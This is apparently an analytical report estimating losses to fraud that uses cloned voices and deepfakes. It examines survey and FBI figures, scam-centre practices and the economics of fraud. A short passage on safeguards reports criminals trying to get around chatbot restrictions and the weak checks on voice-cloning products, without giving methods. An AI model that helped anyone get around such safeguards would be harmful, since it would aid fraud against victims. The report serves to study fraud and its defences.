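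Respondents to the Gallup survey linked 12% of scams to AI or a deepfake. The FBI's figure is lower, at 2.2%, perhaps because a survey question can prompt people to think about AI in a way that a complaint form does not.

### McAfee's "one in four"

The most widely repeated survey result is that one in four people has experienced an AI voice scam or knows someone who has. McAfee, which sells protection against online fraud, commissioned the survey. The research company MSI-ACI emailed invitations to adults in seven countries between 13 and 19 April 2023, and 7,054 people completed an online questionnaire, about 1,000 in each country.

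Survey respondents answered the question "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Ten per cent said it had happened to them and 15% said it had happened to someone they knew, which add up to the "one in four" figure. Asking about acquaintances inflates the result, because one victim with 20 friends in the survey could produce 20 positive answers.

The average also combines countries with very different rates. In India, 20% said it had happened to them, compared with 14% in the United States and 8% in Britain. ScamVerify, a company that keeps records of suspected scams, nevertheless reports the result as one in four Americans "targeted by AI voice scams".

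The American figure cannot be squared with reported losses. There are about 260 million adults in the United States, so 14% would be 36 million people. McAfee says that 11% of American victims lost between $5,000 and $15,000. Even if each of these people lost only the minimum:

260 million × 0.14 × 0.11 × $5,000 = about $20 billion

That is more than the $12.5 billion in losses from all online crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023. Under-reporting cannot explain the difference. Victims of distress scams reported just over $5 million in losses in 2025, and 21 times that is about $105 million, or roughly half of one per cent of $20 billion. The survey result is even less likely to be right because ElevenLabs had opened to the public only three months before.

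The problem with the 14% figure is probably that respondents had no way of knowing whether a voice was AI-made, and many may have counted any suspicious call. In the same survey, 36% said they had never heard of AI voice scams, and 70% doubted that they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. Sample size does not explain the problem, since the margin of error on 14% would be about two percentage points with 1,009 randomly chosen Americans.

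McAfee also found that 77% of victims lost money, counting as a victim anyone who said the scam had happened to them. The headline of Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* applies the 77% to everyone who received such a call, which is a fair reading of McAfee's result. The result itself is implausible. According to the FTC, only 38% of people who reported a fraud to it in 2024 had lost money, and the share among everyone targeted is probably lower, because people who lose money have more reason to report.

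A newer McAfee survey, *State of the Scamiverse* (2026), has the same weakness. It reports that Americans see three deepfakes a day on average. More than a third of respondents said they weren't confident they could identify a deepfake scam, so the average is a guess at how often people see something they may not recognise. AARP describes McAfee's earlier figure of 2.6 a day as a count of scams, but a deepfake can also be a joke or a lawful advertisement.

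Survey estimates of fraud can vary severalfold depending on how they define victims. In a 2017 FTC survey, almost 16% of American consumers had been victims of fraud in the past year. In a 2023 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, 78% of people worldwide had "experienced" a scam in the past year. That arguably includes people who received a fraudulent text and deleted it, though few would call them victims. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) cites both surveys.

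### Where the $12.5 billion and $40 billion come from

ScamVerify puts worldwide losses to AI fraud at $12.5 billion in 2025 and attributes the figure to the FBI and the credit-reporting company Experian. The FBI's own figure for AI-related losses that year was one-fourteenth as large. But $12.5 billion was the FBI's total for all online crime in 2023, and also the FTC's total for all fraud in 2024. Someone has probably relabelled one of those totals as AI fraud.

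ScamVerify also projects AI fraud losses of $40 billion in 2027. It credits the figure to Juniper Research, but it appears to come from the consultancy Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total for all online crime that year, so the $40 billion forecast covers fraud with and without AI. Many who repeat it treat it as a forecast of AI fraud alone.

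AI-related losses would have to grow 45-fold in two years to reach $40 billion. Losses from all online crime reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, and two more years of growth at that rate would bring even that total to only about $33 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation's $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud is also about 7.1 times the FBI's figure for AI-related complaints, so it appears to be the FBI's number scaled up by a general allowance for unreported crime. Scaling it up doesn't separate fraud that uses cloned voices or faces from fraud that uses chatbots. beSpacific describes the $6.3 billion as an addition, but the FBI's total already includes its AI-related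 losses.

### A range for calls

The lowest reasonable estimate of losses to cloned-voice calls is about $5 million, the amount Americans reported losing to distress scams in 2025. Even this may be too high for family calls alone, since it may include scams in which the caller didn't use a cloned voice.

The highest figure supported by the complaints comes from adding all AI-related losses in three other categories where a clone could help:

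$5 million (distress) + $30.3 million (business email compromise) + $7.1 million (government impersonation) + $2.9 million (extortion) = about $45 million

The sum includes extortion because the FBI may classify some fake kidnappings that way. It excludes fake technical support because victims don't know what the supposed technician should sound like. The total is a high estimate of losses to cloned voices and faces, since it includes frauds in which AI only wrote the emails. It equals 0.2% of all losses reported to the FBI.

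One large corporate fraud could make this range too low. The $108 million bank transfer of February 2026, which may have involved a cloned voice, was more than twice the upper figure for all of 2025.

### A range for advertisements

People who complained of AI-related investment fraud reported losing $632 million. That is the upper limit on reported losses to investment fraud that began with a deepfake advertisement, but many of the cases began in other ways. Fraudsters also find victims through text messages and dating apps, and they use AI to run thousands of chats at once.

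Investment club scams are a closer match for deepfake fraud. The FBI says they use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and other trusted figures. Americans made about 1,600 complaints about these clubs in 2025 and reported losing $160 million. Some clubs use no deepfakes, so the true figures for deepfake fraud could be lower.

Fraudsters' spending on advertisements gives a rough minimum for their victims' losses. Scammers paid Meta $49 million for political advertisements, many of them deepfakes, and presumably expected to take more than that from their victims. Even spread over a few years, that suggests losses of at least tens of millions of dollars a year.

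The upper figure is less certain, because it leaves out people who lost money to a deepfake and never noticed. Reported losses can't exceed the FTC's total for fraud that began on social media, which was just over $2 billion in 2025, according to Hoodline's *Scam Surge Soaks Americans for $15.9 Billion as Feds Sound Alarm* (2026). That total includes fake shops, romance scams and private messages.

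These ranges cover reported losses in one country. With the Consumer Federation of America's multiplier of 7.1, the upper figures become about $320 million for calls and $4.5 billion for advertisements. With the multiplier of 21 for unreported complaints, they become $950 million and $13 billion. For calls, the highest figure is 190 times the lowest reported one. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. By that rule, nobody can yet usefully estimate what Americans actually lose to voice clones.

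## Is there less of this fraud than the technology allows, and why?

Fraudsters almost certainly use voice clones less than the technology allows. At late-2026 prices, $1 million pays for about nine million automated calls in a cloned voice. If one in 1,000 of those calls brought in $5,000, the total would be about $45 million, roughly the highest estimate of what Americans reported losing to cloned voices in 2025. The most likely reasons are that older kinds of impersonation work without a clone, and that fraudsters spend most of their effort on finding victims, talking to them and moving the money.

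### What criminals discuss on open forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked for signs that generative AI was changing cybercrime. They searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 AI-related threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two people read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

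The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person could run an automated criminal business that now takes a gang to run. In "vibercrime", chatbots would help criminals write code, but the business of crime would stay much the same. The researchers concluded that even "vibercrime" may overstate the change so far.

Forum users used AI mainly in trades that already relied on automation and made small profits, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance fraud. They filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising money, or generated e-books to sell. These schemes often made only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. Beginners got little help from chatbots in writing malicious software and did better with ready-made programs. The researchers found no market for AI agents that run criminal businesses,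 which they would have expected if such agents worked well.

The number of forum threads about voice cloning stayed low and fairly steady for three years, while cloning became cheaper and better. Users who discussed cloned voices and deepfake video in fraud mostly passed on news reports or speculated, though some discussed using deepfakes to get fake accounts past identity checks.

Romance fraud was a partial exception. In early 2025, one forum user described answering people with voice messages in a cloned voice and said this made them more trusting. In a few cases, the same user also made live deepfake video calls. Others disputed how well voice cloning worked. Some thought people had grown wary of automated chats, which made conversation with a real person more valuable.

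The study is weaker evidence about voices than about text and code. Of the 3,203 threads read closely, a language model picked 2,603 for their connection with AI coding, and only 600 came from broader samples. The search terms listed in the paper include "AI" and "generative" but not "deepfake" or "voice". The topic counts may also be too low, because the software left many threads unsorted, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI.

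A more serious limit is that the study covers only forums anyone can join, not invitation-only groups or organised crime. Some conversations may also have moved to apps such as Telegram and Discord. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data offer "little direct insight" into the use of AI impersonation to defraud companies and consumers, which they think is confined to more professional operations.

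### Six stages of criminal innovation

A technology can be cheap and easy to use without changing crime much. To explain why, Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage account by Anderson and colleagues, who compare cybercriminals to start-up founders. A new kind of crime needs the right preconditions, and criminals must then overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill. Next they look for a way to scale up, and run into bottlenecks. Growth depends on defenders being absent or ineffective, and it stops at saturation, when criminals compete for too few victims or other resources.

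The table shows how these stages might apply to fraud with voice clones and deepfakes.

| Stage | Calls in a cloned voice | Deepfake advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Cheap cloning, and recordings on social media | Cheap video, and plenty of footage of public figures |
| Barriers to entry | The telephone number of someone who knows the voice | An advertising account, and in some countries proof of identity |
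| Ways to scale up | Automated calls, which suit voices that many people know | The platform's auction and targeting system |
| Bottlenecks | A new recording and contact for each family, and moving the money | Staff to talk to people who respond, and moving the money |
| Weak defenders | Police can rarely trace callers abroad | Platforms can take days to remove an advertisement |
| Saturation | Families learn to ring back before they pay | Viewers stop believing celebrity endorsements |

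Cheaper cloning helps mainly with the first two stages. A fraudster who can clone any voice for $6 still has to find people who know that voice and collect their money.

### Face swaps and hired performers in scam centres

Organised scam centres use deepfakes much more than the forum users appear to. Many of these compounds are in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. Their staff run online frauds full time, and criminal groups force many of them to work there. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, mostly low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The interviews also covered AI from late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they had used it in their daily work.

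The 34 insiders worked on romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer befriends someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. At least three-quarters of them described AI-made faces, voices or other media as part of the work. A typical use was a short video call with a face swap, to convince the target that the person in the profile pictures was real.

Appearing on screen as someone the victim has never met is easier than imitating the victim's daughter. The face only has to match the profile pictures. The voice doesn't have to match anything unless the scammer has already sent voice messages, so the scammer may not need to clone one.

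Scammers still do most of their work by text. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built up their trust this way, and Gressel and colleagues describe video calls as rare. But rare calls can add up in a large operation. If each of those 261 people handled 30 conversations and each victim got one video call in 60 days, the division would make about 130 video calls a day.

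Scam centres hire people to appear on video calls with victims. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* describes performers who use live face-swapping software to handle dozens or even hundreds of calls a day. The software can give a performer the right face, but a person still has to charm the victim and answer questions.

Other fraudsters use attractive people without necessarily changing their faces. Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* describes men and women who advertise themselves for such work in Cambodia. The same blog's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* reports on a monthly subscription that offers voice recordings and videos to scammers who work alone. This trade suggests that human performers are still worth paying for, even though face-swapping software is cheap.

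There are signs that this fraud is growing, but there is no good count of it. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) recorded a rise of more than 600% in mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups in Southeast Asia on the online platforms it monitored in the first half of 2024. This figure doesn't measure the number of frauds, and such a large percentage rise could have started from a small number of mentions.

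In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a ring that had used AI-made faces on video calls to promote a fake cryptocurrency platform. The ring took more than $46 million, according to *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026). By July 2026, UNODC was listing live deepfake video and voice calls among the tools of organised crime, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). UNODC estimated 2025 losses to scams of every kind at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. Its estimate for 2023, $18 billion to $37 billion, covered only East and Southeast Asia.

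### When a cheaper or better clone raises profits

A fraudster's expected profit from one attempt is

p × L − c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, L is the amount the fraudster keeps if it does, and c is the cost of the attempt. The success rates and takings in the table are invented. The costs in the last two rows come from the budgets for 1,000 automated calls in 2024 and late 2026.

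| Fraud | p | L | c | Expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fraud | 1% | $5,000 | $1.00 | $49.00 |
| The same at half the cost | 1% | $5,000 | $0.50 | $49.50 |
| The same with twice the success rate | 2% | $5,000 | $1.00 | $99.00 |
| Small fraud at 2024 prices | 0.4% | $50 | $0.35 | −$0.15 |
| Small fraud at late-2026 prices | 0.4% | $50 | $0.11 | $0.09 |

Halving the cost of the large fraud raises its profit by 1%, while doubling its success rate roughly doubles the profit. Cost matters much more for the small fraud, because a lower cost turns a loss into a profit. Cheaper cloning should therefore encourage mass calls for small sums more than kidnapping hoaxes or impersonations of chief executives.

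By this formula, family-emergency scammers should nearly always use a cloned voice. Finding a recording and a phone number and making the clone would add about $1.40 per family. If a successful call brings in $5,000, cloning covers its cost if it adds one success in every 3,600 calls.

The calculation changes if time is scarcer than money. Suppose a caller without a clone spends three minutes on each call and succeeds once in 1,000 calls. The caller makes 20 calls an hour and takes $100 on average. Five minutes of research per family would cut this to 7.5 calls an hour. To keep taking $100 an hour, the caller would need the clone to raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.27%, and no experiment has shown whether it does. Fraudsters who automate the research would need a smaller improvement.

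INTERPOL (2026) calls AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The figure probably comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that Chainalysis found scam operations with links to AI suppliers took in $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. These amounts are revenue, not profit.

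The comparison also can't show that AI caused the difference. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis identified the AI users by their cryptocurrency payments for AI tools. An operation that already makes more money can afford more tools, and the tools could have been chatbots rather than cloning software.

According to figures reported by ForkLog, AI-linked operations took $4,838 a day in 35.1 payments, and the others took $518 in 3.89 payments. The average payment was almost the same, at about $138 and $133, so the extra money came almost entirely from more payments. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* concludes that AI-linked operations both reached more people and persuaded more of them to pay. The figures can't confirm either claim, because they don't show how many people the scammers approached.

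AI may also improve the success rate with text alone. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange text messages for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human four (18%). The sample was small, the two apps were different, and the human partners had only six hours of training. But if AI can improve results this much through text, scam centres have less reason to invest in AI voices.

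### Older impersonation still works

The grandparent scam prosecuted in Vermont took more than $21 million, with no mention of cloned voices. Fake text messages about unpaid road tolls took $1 billion from Americans over three years, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $333 million a year, several times the highest estimate of reported losses to cloned-voice calls. Scammers don't need a voice to send a text about a toll, and they can send the same message to every driver in a state.

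OpenAI found a similar preference for simple tools in a job scam that appeared to operate from Cambodia. The scammers used its models mainly to translate short messages between English and Urdu. OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, so the same group could have cloned voices with other companies' tools. Investment scams, romance scams, advance-fee fraud and business email compromise all existed before voice cloning and remain the most common types of fraud worldwide, according to the security company Bitdefender's summary of INTERPOL's assessment.

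Some professional fraudsters pay for better fakes, which is evidence against the explanation that older methods work well enough. Scam centres hire performers and run face-swapping software, which they would have no reason to do if text messages convinced everyone. The worker at Arup paid only after a deepfake video call had overcome his doubts. Older methods may be good enough for most frauds, while deepfakes help with victims who have doubts and a lot of money.

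### Finding victims and moving money

Finding and keeping victims takes a lot of work, as the staffing of scam centres shows, and cloning software does little of it. Workers find out early whether a target has money and is lonely or trusting, and drop those who seem unpromising.

Moving the money also takes specialists. INTERPOL reports that fraud networks increasingly work with separate money-laundering groups. UNODC found that crime groups in Southeast Asia share financial and operational infrastructure (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). A beginner who can clone a voice may have no way to collect $5,000 that police couldn't trace to his own bank account.

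Large groups have mostly solved the problem of moving the money, which is the main evidence against this explanation. The group in the New York indictment allegedly took more than $129 million, and the losses in Asia show that syndicates can move far more. That difficulty may explain why so few amateurs commit this kind of fraud, but it doesn't explain why an established syndicate would avoid voice clones.

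Fraudsters can also use AI to find and talk to victims. The Next Web argues that the need for trained staff used to limit how many people a network could approach, and that AI has removed this limit. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed disagreed, saying that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models. Their account may already be out of date, because the cost of the language model in the budgets for 1,000 automated calls fell from $25 in 2024 to $3 in late 2026.

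### Safeguards and beginners

Safeguards seem to slow beginners who want to misuse chatbots. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, forum users struggled to get around the restrictions on popular models, and that most of the methods they found stopped working within about a week. Some users turned to older models they could run themselves, but these were slower and less capable. The researchers concluded that even imperfect safeguards add enough trouble and expense to discourage large-scale misuse.

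This is poor evidence about voice cloning, because the safeguards there are weaker. Four of the six products that Consumer Reports tested only asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice, so a beginner would have had no technical barrier to bypass. The researchers also saw forum users selling fake nude images of real women, and suggest that the prices of such services could show how well safeguards work. By that measure, voice-cloning safeguards do little, since an ordinary subscription costs $6 a month.

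Fraud is hard for filters to detect because so much of it looks innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular filters, which flagged none of them. Most of the messages were friendly and supportive, and the request for money came late.

Having to pay may deter some people, because police can trace them through their payment details. A gang that buys accounts in other people's names would be less deterred than a teenager playing a prank or a consultant with a career to protect.

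### How quickly criminals adopt new tools

Hughes and colleagues give several reasons to expect slow adoption. Criminals have no outside investors to pay for failed experiments, can't openly share what they learn, and already have scripts that make money. Gressel and colleagues found no scam centre that had automated the whole process of winning a victim's trust, although some were testing tools that let one worker hold several conversations at once.

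But criminals adopt a tool quickly when it fits the way they already work. All 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT in their daily work two to three years after its release. They copied victims' messages into it and pasted its replies back into the chat, so nobody had to reorganise the business. People were abusing ElevenLabs within days of its 2023 launch. UNODC also says crime groups change their tactics rapidly, according to DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026).

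Slow adoption explains the lack of fully automated fraud better than it explains the limited use of voice clones, which take minutes to make. If it were the main reason there is less fraud than the technology allows, interest in voice cloning should have grown as the tools improved, but on the forums it stayed flat for three years. Organised groups may be on a different path, since they were already using live face swaps by 2024.

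### Clones that nobody recognises

Some voice-clone fraud must be missing from official figures, because those figures depend on victims noticing the fraud, and listeners often mistake a clone for the real person. Thomson Reuters cites academic research suggesting that 85% of fraud victims never report the crime to anyone.

Under-reporting alone can't explain why clones appear in such a small share of reports. Suppose 200 of 1,000 frauds involve a clone and 15% of victims report the fraud, whether or not a clone was used. Of the 150 reports, 30 will come from people who heard a clone, which is still 20%. The share shrinks only if those people report less often than other victims or don't realise what they heard. If only one in five of the 30 mentions a clone, the share drops to 6 in 150, or 4%.

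Some types of fraud are easier for victims to notice than others. After a family-emergency scam, the victim soon learns that the relative was safe and the voice on the phone was fake. Voice cloning is now so familiar that victims may suspect it too often. Yet fake relatives of any kind accounted for less than 2% of the AARP helpline's reports, so unnoticed clones of relatives' voices could account for only a small share.

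A victim of romance-baiting may realise that the woman on a video call was a crook but never find out that her face was a deepfake. Similarly, an employee who took a short call from a fake chief executive may blame the loss on a forged email. Counting unrecognised deepfakes could therefore add many cases of investment and business fraud, but would probably add far fewer family-emergency scams.

### Is the gap smaller for advertisements?

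Fraud through deepfake advertisements is probably closer to the level the technology allows than fraud through voice-cloned calls. This is an inference from how the two frauds work, because nobody has measured how far each falls short of that level. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice can use it on a few relatives, while one clip of a celebrity can reach millions of people. With an advertisement, the fraudster also doesn't have to answer questions, can easily find footage of public figures, and can rely on the platform to find the audience.

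The Starmer advertisements show how few victims such a campaign needs to cover its costs. At the maximum figures for spending and reach, they cost about 2.4 pence per person reached. If each victim lost £1,000, one victim in every 42,000 people reached would cover the advertising. The clips cost so little to make that free software would hardly change this. A more convincing clip could make a much bigger difference, since doubling the number of victims would double the takings.

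Reported losses fit the inference. Americans lost up to $632 million in 2025 to frauds that may have begun with a deepfake advertisement, 14 times the upper figure for calls. But Stone notes that some of the AI-made celebrities and executives in these frauds appeared in video calls, so part of that money may belong in the figure for calls.

Many fraudulent advertisements may not need a deepfake. Horwitz's test advertisements impersonated nobody and still drew dozens of enquiries. If most scam advertisements don't use a famous face, fraudsters are using deepfakes far less than they could.

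Advertisements are also easier to count than calls, because most calls leave no recording. Part of the apparent difference could therefore come from better records of advertisements.

People who click on a fraudulent investment advertisement usually end up talking to a fraudster, so a gang with 20 staff can't handle a million replies. Sellers of fake health products avoid this limit because customers can pay on the page. If the need for conversation limits this fraud, deepfakes should be more common in scam advertisements for pills and creams than in those for investments. A platform could test this by taking a random sample of the scam advertisements it removes and comparing how often each kind uses deepfakes of real people.
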